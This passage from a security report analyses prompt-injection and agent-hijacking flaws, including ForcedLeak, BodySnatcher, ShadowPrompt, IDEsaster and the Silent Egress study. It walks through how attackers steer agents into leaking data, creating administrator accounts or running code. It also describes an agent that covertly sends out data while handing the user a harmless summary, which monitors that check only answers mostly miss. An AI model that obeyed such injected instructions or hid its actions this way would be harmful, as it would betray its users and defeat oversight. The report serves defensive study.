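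The second change is broader than the first because it covers every address an agent writes, not just one expired domain. It still depends on the list of trusted domains, because a listed domain that expires, or that forwards requests as Bing and Teams did, would let data out again. Noma seems to have recognised the risk of expiry, since it told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the new controls were also meant to keep the trusted domains properly maintained.

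Neither change stops an agent from following instructions in a form. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (April 2026) reported that another security company had again used public forms to extract data through Agentforce, and also through Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors then issued patches.

Itay Ravia, who wrote the account of EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of it aimed at Salesforce. He expected more such flaws in agents that retrieve documents before they answer. The two attacks have the same structure, though EchoLeak used an email and ForcedLeak used a form. But a defender who had read about EchoLeak and checked every trusted website for services that forward requests could still have missed an expired domain.

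### The Excel flaw

The flaw Microsoft patched in Excel on 10 March 2026 is often described in similar terms, but there is little public evidence. Microsoft (2026) classes it as cross-site scripting and describes how data gets out only as "unintended network egress" by Copilot's agent mode. It calls the attack zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. The flaw can't be triggered through the Preview Pane, which shows a file's contents without opening it. The person who reported the flaw is anonymous. Microsoft knew of no attacks and rated future exploitation unlikely.

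TrendAI ZDI called the bug "fascinating" and expects more attacks like it. It has rarely seen flaws that only leak information rated critical, but it thought the rating made sense here. It also inferred that an attacker would get only what the logged-on user could already open, but noted that Microsoft hadn't confirmed this.

Microsoft has not explained how an attacker's content reaches Excel, how the flaw influences Copilot, where the data goes or what the patch changed. Other accounts have guessed at these details, and they disagree. PC Perspective's *Leveraging Copilot In Excel To Steal Data Without Any User Interaction* (2026) suggests that the attack starts with an altered SharePoint or Teams link. *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a script hidden in a workbook. The workbook is perhaps the more natural guess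 for Excel, but Microsoft has confirmed neither. It is also uncertain whether the attack is "zero-click", since the NVD scored the flaw as requiring some action by the victim.

The age of the flaw isn't public either. In its CVE record, Microsoft (2026) lists affected versions starting from 16.0.1, but Office version numbers have begun with 16.0 since the 2016 edition, so this doesn't show when the bug appeared. According to the same record, Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 11 February, about four weeks before the patch. That date helps show when Microsoft was handling the report, but not how long the faulty code had existed. The bug may have been in Excel for years, or it may have arrived with Copilot's agent mode.

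For the same reason, nobody outside Microsoft can say with confidence that the flaw used to be minor. ZDI's description of it as "simple" refers to the type of bug. Perhaps code running inside Excel could do little until Copilot gave it a way to send data over the network. Microsoft's wording fits that explanation, but it also fits a flaw in newly written code that connects Excel to Copilot.

Unlike the other fixes, this one required customers to install an update, because this version of Excel runs on their own computers. Those who put it off remained exposed. Sophos points out that Microsoft's list of affected products includes the Microsoft 365 subscription but not the standalone edition of Office. This is consistent with the flaw depending on Copilot, but doesn't prove that it does.

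### What the four cases share and where they differ

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's article of the same title, Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. SearchLeak and ForcedLeak also fit this description. In all three, the agent brought the private data and the attacker's text together, and another part of the product provided the way out.

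The Excel flaw probably reverses these roles. Microsoft's short description suggests that an attacker would get in through the web flaw and send data out through Copilot's network access. A company that had blocked every way to leak data through images could still have been vulnerable.

| Case | What the employee did | Attacker's way in | Way out for the data | Where the repair took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
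| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Search text in the link | Bing's image search | Microsoft's servers |
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | An email | A Teams service | Microsoft's servers |
| ForcedLeak | Asked the agent about a lead | A public web form | An expired domain | Salesforce's servers |
| Excel | Nothing, according to Microsoft | Cross-site scripting, details not public | Copilot's network access | Customers' computers |

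In every case, the attacker did not need an account at the victim's company, because the agent worked with an employee's permissions. Microsoft knew of no real attacks that used its three flaws. It is less clear whether anyone exploited ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News passed on advice that customers should search their existing leads for suspicious instructions.

The cases also differ in how much was old. Bing's image search and the Teams service did not depend on Copilot, but the allowlists that included them belonged to Copilot's own pages, and Microsoft may have written or approved those lists when it built the pages. Because neither service was malfunctioning and the lists may have been new, a search through old bug reports might have found nothing to reopen.

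## Weak identity checks that came to control an agent

SearchLeak, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak all depended on an agent's access to private data. An agent can also give an attacker the power to change things. Older programs sometimes check only loosely who is using them, because a stranger who gets past the check can't do much. A chatbot that answers questions about office opening hours, for example, hardly needs to know who is asking. If its maker later lets it start an agent that can create user accounts, a check designed only for such questions also controls who can create accounts.

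Researchers described two such cases in early 2026. In BodySnatcher, a stranger could pose as a company's administrator and give orders to its agents. In ShadowPrompt, a website could similarly give orders to an agent in a visitor's browser.

### ServiceNow's chatbot

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support and human resources. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), 85% of Fortune 500 companies use it. ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what an employee wants, picks a matching workflow that a developer wrote in advance, and follows the steps. Typical workflows reset a password or file a support ticket. The chatbot can take only the actions that the developer included. Despite its name, it isn't an agent in the sense used here, because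 no language model chooses its actions.

Employees can also use the chatbot from other programs, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. Those programs send messages to an interface called the Virtual Agent API, which has to establish two things:

1. **Which program is sending the message.** The program presents a secret, which works like a password for that connection.
2. **Which person is writing.** The connection's settings determine how ServiceNow matches the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account. Once it has done so, the chatbot treats everything that person writes as coming from the account's owner.

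Aaron Costello, who leads research at the security company AppOmni, found that ServiceNow had shipped several connections on which both checks were very weak. They used the same unchanging secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any company where these connections were active. They also matched people to accounts by email address alone, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity. If an outsider with the secret gave an administrator's email address, the chatbot would treat the outsider as the administrator.

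### Why the flaws did little by themselves

AppOmni judged the security risk of these two problems alone to be "relatively minimal". The shared secret gave its holder no special rights. Combined with the email matching, it allowed impersonation, but only in conversation with a chatbot that followed fixed workflows.

The worst outcome AppOmni describes at this stage is a form of phishing. At companies that let the chatbot pass a conversation to a human, an attacker could write to the support staff under a trusted colleague's name and ask them, for instance, to set up an account for a contractor. This was awkward because the attacker couldn't see the staff's replies, which went to an address that was fixed in the connection's settings and outside the attacker's control.

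This assessment may be slightly too mild. AppOmni mentions that some companies let employees order hardware through the chatbot, and an impostor could perhaps have started an order in someone else's name. But the damage would still have been limited to what that company's developers had programmed the chatbot to do.

### What changed when the chatbot could start agents

ServiceNow had created the faulty connections so that AI agents from other companies could pass work to its own agents through a shared standard called Agent2Agent. It also built a separate interface for this, which did require callers to log in. That interface rewrote each request in the chatbot's format and placed it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal workflow started the agent.

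Costello found that a message to the older chatbot interface could start the same internal workflow directly. An attacker could therefore skip the login and need to pass only the two weak checks.

Any agent that was switched on would run for a user with the necessary permissions, even where the customer had not deployed it, contrary to what was generally understood. The attacker could choose which user to impersonate. ServiceNow also gave every customer who installed its AI agent application a set of example agents, one of which had a tool that could create a record in any table. Because ServiceNow stores user accounts and their assigned roles as records in tables, this tool could create an administrator.

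Costello demonstrated the attack without having an account on the target system:

1. Writing as an administrator, he asked the example agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role.
2. The agent paused before each change to ask for confirmation, because ServiceNow had set the tool to work under supervision. Its question went to the fixed reply address, where Costello couldn't read it. He waited a few seconds and sent his approval anyway.
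3. The agent created the account and assigned the role.
4. Costello set a password through the normal "forgot password" page and logged in with full control.

The one-way channel had made phishing difficult, but it hardly hindered this attack because the result took effect inside ServiceNow and the attacker didn't need a reply. Assigning a role requires the new account's internal identifier, which the attacker couldn't see, but the agent had it because it had just created the account.

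The confirmation step also failed, because the agent asked for approval from whoever had started the conversation, which here was the attacker. The step would have helped a real administrator catch a mistake by the agent.

Costello told TechInformed, a technology news site, that the harm would grow with the number of powerful agents a company had built. He also warned that investigators can't tell from the conversation logs whether somebody has impersonated the user. They would have to look for other signs, such as a network address the administrator doesn't normally use, or a new account with an email address outside the company.

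### The repair

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and provided patches for customers who run the software themselves, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw before the fix.

The public catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared only on 12 January 2026. The Stack reports that ServiceNow told Costello it had waited to give customers running their own systems time to patch. The entry lists a critical severity score of 9.3.

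ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent from customers' systems. The new secret kept strangers out, and removing the agent took away the authority they would have gained. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes" because a customer could recreate the problem by building an equally powerful agent and connecting it just as carelessly. AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever a connection links a person to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation. It also advises companies to review agents before deployment and switch off any they no longer use.

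ServiceNow has since added more general controls, described in its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* (2025). One, called role masking, restricts an agent to the permissions of chosen roles. Such an agent would not automatically gain all of an administrator's powers when an administrator, or someone posing as one, gives it a task. A later patch made newly activated systems, but not existing ones, deny access to agents by default, where earlier releases had allowed it. Existing customers presumably have to tighten their own settings. The notes don't link either control to BodySnatcher.

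### Was BodySnatcher a dormant bug?

The published accounts differ on where the weakness came from. ThaiCERT, summarising an article in the security publication Dark Reading, blames ServiceNow for connecting new agents to a "legacy" chatbot with weak authentication. If that is right, the bug predated the agents, and adding them made it serious.

In AppOmni's more detailed account, the AI agent application introduced the faulty connections, starting with version 5.0.24. The older interface allowed badly configured connections, but it also let administrators require a second proof of identity. ServiceNow chose the weak settings when it added connections for agents. On this account, BodySnatcher doesn't count as a dormant bug, because its flaws arrived with the agent.

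Two pieces of evidence weakly suggest the opposite. Costello told The Stack that the flaw began when ServiceNow expanded the old chatbot and recycled a credential that had given access only to the chatbot's limited functions. If the secret was in use before ServiceNow added agents, the case resembles Google's API keys, where an old credential gained new powers. But AppOmni's article ties the shared secret to the new connections, and "recycled" may mean only that ServiceNow used one secret for several of them. The catalogue entry also lists the chatbot interface as affected from version 0 up to the fix. That could mean the flaw had always been there, but vendors often write 0 just to cover every earlier version.

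ServiceNow also shipped the connections before the feature they were meant to serve. In *How to Expose ServiceNow AI Agent Studio Agent as A2A Server*, maryammousa (2025) asked on ServiceNow's forum in October how to let outside agents contact one built on the platform. A reply on 20 October, three days before Costello's report, said that this was "not yet a generally available feature" and would arrive in December. warren_chan, a ServiceNow employee, later confirmed that the December release introduced it. Before then, the connections already accepted messages that could start agents, though a reviewer might have considered them harmless because no customer was using them yet. There is no evidence that the flaw existed before the agents did.

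BodySnatcher is best described as a new flaw that relied on an old assumption. While the chatbot could run only fixed workflows, mistakes in identifying its users were unlikely to do much harm. Those mistakes became more dangerous once the chatbot could start agents, but the login requirement applied only to the new interface. A search of old bug reports would probably have found nothing, so someone would have had to check what a message to the old interface could now trigger.

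ServiceNow customers may have dormant bugs of this kind. Suppose a company connected its own chat program years ago and matched employees by email address alone. That mistake was minor while the chatbot only filed tickets, but it could become serious once the company installed agents. AppOmni warns that similar settings could still exist in customers' own code and in other companies' products, although it gives no examples.

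It is also unclear which part of BodySnatcher was the bug. ServiceNow's catalogue entry describes impersonation but classifies the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the example agent better than the identity check. Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) puts more weight on the identity check. It argues that the AI model wasn't at fault, and that fixed passwords and poor identity checks are familiar errors that ordinary testing and design reviews can find. Snyk sells such testing, but it is right about the errors. By AppOmni's assessment, though, a reviewer who found them without knowing about the agents would have had good reason to rate them low.

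### ShadowPrompt

ShadowPrompt, which the security company Koi published in March 2026, is closer to a dormant bug. It affected Anthropic's Chrome browser extension, which had more than three million users. The extension puts Anthropic's model, Claude, in a sidebar, where it can open and read web pages, click, and type on the user's behalf.

The extension could receive a task from a web page and pass it to Claude, a feature that supported a demonstration for new users. It accepted tasks from every subdomain of Claude's website. A subdomain is a separately named part of a site, often on its own servers and sometimes run by another company. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that distinguishes people from automated programs, with code from a supplier called Arkose Labs. The extension would therefore also accept tasks from Arkose's code.

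Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, noticed a version number in the CAPTCHA's web address and tried lower numbers until one led to an older version that was still online. This version accepted messages without checking which website sent them, and it displayed their text without filtering out code. Together, these mistakes created a cross-site scripting flaw that the current version didn't have.

#### With and without the extension

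Koi says little about what the XSS could do by itself, only that it let an attacker's code run on the CAPTCHA's subdomain. Browsers normally prevent code on one subdomain from reading pages on another, so the attacker probably couldn't have read a user's conversations on the main Claude site this way. The code might have been able to read some cookies (small files that can keep a user logged in) if Anthropic shared them across subdomains, but Koi doesn't report this.

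With the extension installed, the same flaw gave an attacker control of an agent. The attacker's website loaded the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and ran code in it that sent the extension a task. The extension passed the task to Claude as though the user had typed it. Koi says an attacker could have read files in Google Drive, exported past conversations with Claude or sent emails in the victim's name. In its demonstration, a malicious website obtained a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Google account. The victim only had to visit the website, without clicking anything or approving a request.

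Koi doesn't date the old CAPTCHA version, so it's unclear whether the XSS was older than the extension, as a strictly dormant bug would have to be. It was still the kind of flaw that people leave alone. Ordinary visitors received the current version, so nobody had an obvious reason to remove the old one.

#### Two repairs

Yomtov reported the attack to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept tasks only from the exact address of the main Claude site. According to The Hacker News, the repaired version is 1.0.41.

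Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still at risk while the XSS remained. Koi reported the XSS to Arkose Labs on 3 February. Arkose fixed it on 19 February, and the old version is no longer accessible.

The January fix protected everyone who had updated the extension, and would have worked against XSS flaws on other subdomains too. The February fix helped people who hadn't updated, but it removed only one XSS flaw. Anthropic at first closed the report, which suggests that it considered the XSS unimportant once the extension no longer trusted the subdomain. That was probably correct for users with the new version.

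The January fix made the check stricter by restricting messages to one address, but it still left a gap. In May, the security company LayerX described ClaudeBleed, a later flaw in the same extension. The extension checked that a message came from Claude's website, but not which code on the page had sent it. As a result, any other Chrome extension could give Claude commands, even one that had asked for no permissions when the user installed it. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* also attributes the flaw to trust in where a command came from, together with lax permissions.

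### When the attacker speaks as the user

In both BodySnatcher and ShadowPrompt, the attacker's words reached the model as the user's own request. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, by contrast, the model had to wrongly treat text in an email or a form as instructions. SearchLeak is an intermediate case, because the attacker's text arrived as an employee's search, but only after the employee clicked a link.

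As with SearchLeak, training a model to ignore instructions in documents gives little protection here. The model might refuse a request that looks harmful no matter who makes it, but administrators routinely create accounts, and people often ask assistants to send emails. Little in such a request shows that it came from somebody else.

Costello's earlier work on ServiceNow shows the contrast. CyberScoop reports that AppOmni had found a way for a user with few permissions to hide instructions in a data field. When the agent of a more powerful user later processed that field, it could follow the instructions and recruit other agents to help. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. A model that was better at separating data from instructions could have resisted it, but the same improvement would have made no difference to BodySnatcher. (Whether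 the agent in BodySnatcher was a confused deputy is a separate question, since it was acting with the permissions of the person it believed it was serving.)

In ShadowPrompt, the attacker gained the authority of anyone who visited the malicious page, including on the websites where that person was logged in. A BodySnatcher attacker could instead choose the most powerful person at a company, and needed only that person's email address and the shared secret, so the victim didn't have to visit a page or be at work.

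Asking for approval can help in either situation, but only if the question reaches the real user. ServiceNow's agent asked, but it accepted the attacker's answer because the answer came through the same conversation as the request. A confirmation sent to the administrator's phone, or shown on a page that requires a fresh login, would have reached the real administrator, who knew nothing about the new account.

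## Ordinary editor features that an agent can set off

BodySnatcher and ShadowPrompt both depended on weak checks of who was giving instructions. An agent can also make a feature dangerous even when the feature works as intended. Many programs react automatically to what a file contains. This was mostly safe when users had written the file themselves or had chosen to trust whoever did. Once an agent can also write files, an outsider who steers the agent can trigger the same reactions.

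Code editors have many such features. Besides displaying text, a modern editor checks code for errors, builds and tests programs, and looks things up online, and the files in a project can tell it how to do these jobs. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, his research into what happens when vendors add agents to these editors. (The name comes from IDE, or integrated development environment, the usual term for an editor of this kind.)

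### IDEsaster

Over six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and coding assistants, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, Zed and Junie. Twenty-four of the flaws have CVE numbers. He told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several of the attacks worked on every product he tested.

The totals make the flaws sound more varied than they are. Ten of the CVE numbers belong to just three kinds of attack, each repeated across several products. Many AI coding tools are built on the same few editors or plug into them, so they inherit the same features. The attacks have three steps in common:

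1. **Outside text steers the agent.** The instructions may be in a web page, a project file or the output of a tool. They can even be in characters that a person can't see but the model can read.
2. **The agent writes a file it is allowed to write.** The file is normally part of the project the developer is working on, so writing it looks like ordinary work.
3. **The editor reacts.** It contacts a web address given in the file, or runs a program that the file specifies.

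An attacker can steal data by getting the agent to read something private and put it into a web address in a file. The editor then contacts that address to look up information about the file, and the request carries the data out, as image requests did in EchoLeak. An attacker can also run code by getting the agent to change the project's settings so that one of the editor's routine jobs starts a program the attacker chose. That program has the developer's permissions, which often cover a company's source code and encryption keys.

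Earlier attacks on coding agents typically used a faulty tool or changed the agent's own configuration. The IDEsaster attacks could succeed even when all the agent's tools worked properly, because the damage came from features of the editor itself.

### "Secure for AI"

Marzouk argues that the makers of AI editors left the base editor out of their threat model, meaning their account of how somebody might attack the product. "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years," he told The Hacker News. His results support this, because every product he tested had the problem, which is hard to explain by carelessness at one or two companies.

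Marzouk probably overstates it for Microsoft, which makes Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the editor Cursor is based on. Months before he published, VS Code began asking for confirmation before an agent edits sensitive files, according to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). His reports may have prompted that change, though, since he works at Microsoft, according to the security company ReversingLabs.

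Marzouk proposes a principle he calls "Secure for AI". Vendors already try to make products secure by design and by default, and he wants them also to consider how somebody could misuse the AI components a product has now or will have later. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told ReversingLabs that vendors should reassess every feature of the base editor based on what an autonomous agent could do with it.

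That is hard because an editor's maker doesn't control all of its features. Other companies and volunteers write extensions for VS Code, and these can react to files in ways Microsoft doesn't know about. The principle is still useful as a prompt to review old features that nobody would otherwise check. Marzouk expects similar gaps in automated build systems, cloud environments and collaboration software, according to *Exploiting AI IDEs*, Resilient Cyber's notes to a podcast interview with him.

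### When a feature counts as a bug

VS Code also had an ordinary bug that an agent made worse. The editor keeps a list of trusted websites and asks for confirmation before it opens a link to any other site. FreeBSD's *vscode -- security feature bypass vulnerability* (2025) describes a mistake in how VS Code compared addresses with this list, which let a specially written address pass as trusted. The bug mattered little when a person clicked a link, because they missed one warning and then saw the page open in their browser. But the agent's tool for fetching web pages relied on the same list, so an attacker who could inject instructions could make the agent fetch such an address without the user having a chance to stop it.

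Microsoft fixed the mistake in May 2025 and, according to its *VS Code* advisory, reviewed where else the editor used the list. If the faulty comparison predated the fetching tool, it was a dormant bug in the strict sense, because it was a mistake even without an agent.

The lookup feature in IDEsaster contained no such mistake, since it is meant to contact the address that a file gives. Before agents, a stranger could learn little more from it than that somebody had opened the file, as with a picture in an email. The feature was safe only as long as whoever wrote the address couldn't see the developer's secrets. An agent following an outsider's instructions can both see the secrets and write the address.

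Old bug reports don't cover features that work as intended. Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence, told ReversingLabs that routine vulnerability scans might miss these attacks for the same reason.

The fix is also more likely to inconvenience users. Cursor turned the lookup feature off by default. In a thread on its forum, *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a developer complained that this removed suggestions and error checks for very common files. The developer agreed that the decision was responsible but called coding without the feature "truly horrible". VS Code already had a more precise control, a list of websites the editor may fetch this information from. A Cursor employee agreed that such a list was the proper solution but couldn't say when Cursor would adopt it.

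Vendors have not agreed on when a feature like this counts as a vulnerability. The lookup attack has CVE numbers for Cursor, Roo Code and Junie but not for GitHub Copilot or Kiro. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that Cursor took three days to fix a way for a project to run code before the developer had trusted it, then closed the report as "informative".

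One workable test for a vulnerability is whether the whole product breaks a promise the vendor makes to its users. For example, Cursor's *Agent Security* promises that agents can't make arbitrary network requests under the default settings. With the lookup feature on, an agent could in effect make one by writing a file. By this test, the combination is a vulnerability even if neither the agent nor the feature is faulty. However, the test favours vendors who promise little.

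### Warnings and approvals

Some vendors answered Marzouk with a warning instead of a fix. Anthropic, for example, added a security warning about Claude Code, its coding agent.

The best defence of warnings comes from a dispute about a different attack. In January 2026, the security company Jamf reported that attackers were sending developers malicious projects, often as part of a supposed job application. VS Code's Workspace Trust check asks developers whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a newly opened folder. If the developer said yes, the editor ran commands stored in the project. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied that an editor has to run code to be useful, and that a developer who trusts a stranger's folder has bypassed the protection (Visual Studio Magazine, *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*, 2026). Critics answered that many people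 click through the question without understanding it.

These attacks involved no agent, so such features weren't entirely safe even with a person in charge. But Imms's argument works better for a stranger's project than for a developer's own. A developer has good reason to trust a folder of their own work. If an agent working there reads a hostile web page and then writes a file, an outsider has in effect written to a folder that is still trusted. Refusing trust isn't practical for anyone who wants to use the agent, because VS Code's restricted mode disables agents, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*. Cursor leaves the trust check off by default.

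Another objection is that the code-running attacks work only if the agent can write files without asking. The Hacker News says AI editors allow this by default for files inside the project, but not every product did. Older versions of Zed had a single switch that let the agent's tools act without approval, and Zed's *Tool Permissions* lists it as off by default. The objection is a good one for products that did ask, since an attacker also needed the developer to have changed a setting or to approve the edit.

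Requiring the developer to approve the agent's changes is a weaker defense against data theft. In Marzouk's tests, data still leaked with approvals and previews turned on. Perhaps the editor reacted to the new file as soon as it displayed the preview, before the developer had approved or rejected the change.

Approval also protects users only if they read what they approve. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* calls confirmation of sensitive actions the primary defence. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests that many have stopped looking closely, though it doesn't show how often they approve a dangerous request, since most requests are probably harmless. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* adds that many developers turn on automatic acceptance.

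It is unclear whether criminals have used these methods. Roger Grimes of the security training company KnowBe4 told ReversingLabs that he knew of no real attack involving both AI and a code editor.

### Editor, agent or the join between them

The editor is arguably at fault, because it contacts addresses and starts programs specified in a file. It may be a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The Jamf attacks show that some of this behaviour was already risky, and restricting it would protect even people who never use an agent.

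The agent makes a mistake when it follows instructions in an outsider's text. But no vendor can yet reliably prevent this, so a product that is safe only if the model never makes that mistake also has a design problem.

Agent makers can also repeat mistakes that editor makers have already corrected. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) describes a flaw that let a project's settings run an attacker's code as soon as a coding agent opened the folder, before the agent asked the user whether to trust it. VS Code had fixed this type of flaw in 2021, but the security company Manifold Security found it in several coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code after a report in April 2026, but the flaw returned in June. The attack needs no prompt injection, and the fault is clearly in the newer products.

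The IDEsaster flaws come mainly from combining two design decisions that rest on different assumptions. Letting an agent edit project files freely is reasonable if those files are only text that a developer will read later, and letting an editor act on project files is reasonable if only trusted people write them. A team could test either decision by itself and find nothing wrong. The company that adds the agent is usually the one combining them, so it is in the best position to notice the conflict, and Marzouk directs his criticism at these companies.

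### What editor makers have changed

Some changes since then limit what the editor does automatically. In February 2026, VS Code turned off by default the feature in Jamf's report, which runs a project's automatic tasks when somebody opens the project (Microsoft, *January 2026 (version 1.109)*, 2026). VS Code's June releases let developers browse a new folder safely before deciding whether to trust it (GitHub, 2026).

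Other changes restrict the agent. Cursor's agent can still edit most project files freely but now needs approval to change configuration files, which blocks the usual route to running code. Zed replaced its single switch with separate rules for each tool.

VS Code's February release also introduced an experimental sandbox, which limits the files and websites that an agent's commands can reach. The sandbox alone would not have stopped the lookup attack, because the editor made the request without running a command. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the sandbox doesn't cover every tool. Marzouk considers isolation the most important control, but he means containers and virtual machines, which can enclose the editor as well as the agent.

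Vendors have also given agents more freedom. In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a mode called Autopilot in which VS Code's agents approved their own actions, and Techzine reported in June that it had become the default. But Microsoft's current guidance describes Autopilot as controlling whether an agent keeps working, not what it may do, so the default may be less permissive than it sounds. In August, Anthropic made a mode with fewer interruptions the default in Claude Code, and it reports that the mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested.

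In January 2026, VS Code began to let agents run certain project scripts without asking, based on the kind of reasoning that Marzouk criticised. Microsoft's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026) gives two reasons: agents work only in trusted folders, and VS Code protects the file that defines these scripts from edits by agents. But according to Microsoft's current guidance, commands or other tools may still be able to change the file, and modes that approve actions automatically can bypass the protection. The scripts are therefore safe to run only if an agent hasn't changed them in one of these ways.

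Editors also keep gaining features that an agent might set off. The February release that turned off automatic tasks also gave VS Code a full web browser, in which developers can sign in to websites. By November, *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) had reported flaws in the built-in browsers of five AI coding tools, including VS Code.

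## The confused deputy: authority used for the wrong party

The code editor in the IDEsaster attacks may have been a confused deputy, using its own authority for an outsider who lacked it. Researchers often explain attacks on AI agents this way. The idea is much older than agents, and its original form fits some recent cases better than others.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also made the compiler keep a file in its own directory with statistics on which language features people used. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that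 directory, which also held the company's billing records.

1. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and agreed.
4. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

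None of the obvious repairs works well. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users sometimes need their output there. It can't refuse to write to its own directory either, because someone with proper access might want the output there. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and the engineers would have to change the compiler whenever they added a new one.

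"When the code was written to produce the output it was correct!" Hardy wrote. The code became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. To notice this in advance, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Google's API keys became dangerous in much the same way, when a new service gave them authority they hadn't had.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the customer's permissions for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which permissions to use for each file. Tymshare's engineers first added a command for switching between the two. They soon found that some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and that not all authority concerned files. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually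 contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler had ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program can use at any time without specifying on whose behalf. Such a program only has to name a file and an operation, and the operating system then checks whether the program has permission. But anyone can learn a file's name, so a user who couldn't write to the billing file could still give its name to the compiler, and the operating system would let the compiler write to it.

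Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A program can't create one from a file's name. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no such capability to give, and so couldn't make the compiler overwrite that file just by supplying its name.

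Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. He had feared that the capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage, but he reported that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms.

Papers on AI agents often use "capability" to mean something a system can do, such as sending email. Below, the word means Hardy's token unless otherwise noted.

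### Two meanings of the term

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal definition close to Hardy's story. Let R be the set of permissions, written as pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when a logged-in user asks for something, the agent uses a resource to provide it, and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

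In words, the user lacks access to the resource, the agent has it, and the agent uses it for the user.

Suppose a company keeps its salary records in a database that Dana, the head of human resources, can open but Sam, in sales, can't. The company then adds an agent whose own account can read everything in the database.

| What happens | Whose permissions the agent uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sam asks for everyone's salaries | The agent's own | Sam gets them |
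| Sam asks for everyone's salaries | Sam's | The database refuses |
| Dana asks for a summary of job applications, and one applicant's text makes the agent send out the salaries | Dana's | The applicant gets them |

Only the case in the first row meets the formal definition of a confused deputy. The second row shows the standard fix, running the agent with the permissions of whoever is asking. That fix doesn't help in the third row, because Dana is allowed to see the salaries.

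Siu and colleagues class the third row as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an agent following instructions from a source that isn't logged in and taking an action that doesn't serve the user's task. Many other writers extend the term "confused deputy" to this case. In this wider sense, the agent may have no more authority than its user, but it uses that authority for an outsider.

Siu and colleagues say that the first row violates their rule about the source of a command, but the formula for that rule accepts any logged-in user, including Sam. The request would violate their separate rule on where information may flow.

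#### Silent Egress

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) use the wider sense in *Silent Egress*. Traditionally, the uncertainty is about which party the deputy is serving. With an agent, they argue, it is about what that party intended, because the agent can't reliably distinguish a user's request to open a web page from instructions on the page. The contrast with Hardy's compiler is perhaps clearer in terms of permissions. The compiler had two sets and no way to keep them apart, while an agent may have only the user's set and fail to keep apart the people whose words it reads.

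The researchers, who work at eBay, built a test assistant that automatically fetched a preview of any web address in a conversation, as many chat programs do. The user asked only for a summary of a page. An attacker could put instructions in the page's title or in a description that readers don't normally see, and the preview added them to the model's input. If the attack worked, the agent sent private data from its session to an outside server and then gave the user a harmless-looking summary.

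Across 480 runs, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time. Checks that looked only at the agent's answers missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the stolen data over several requests reduced the measured leakage per request by 73% and got past simple filters for sensitive data.

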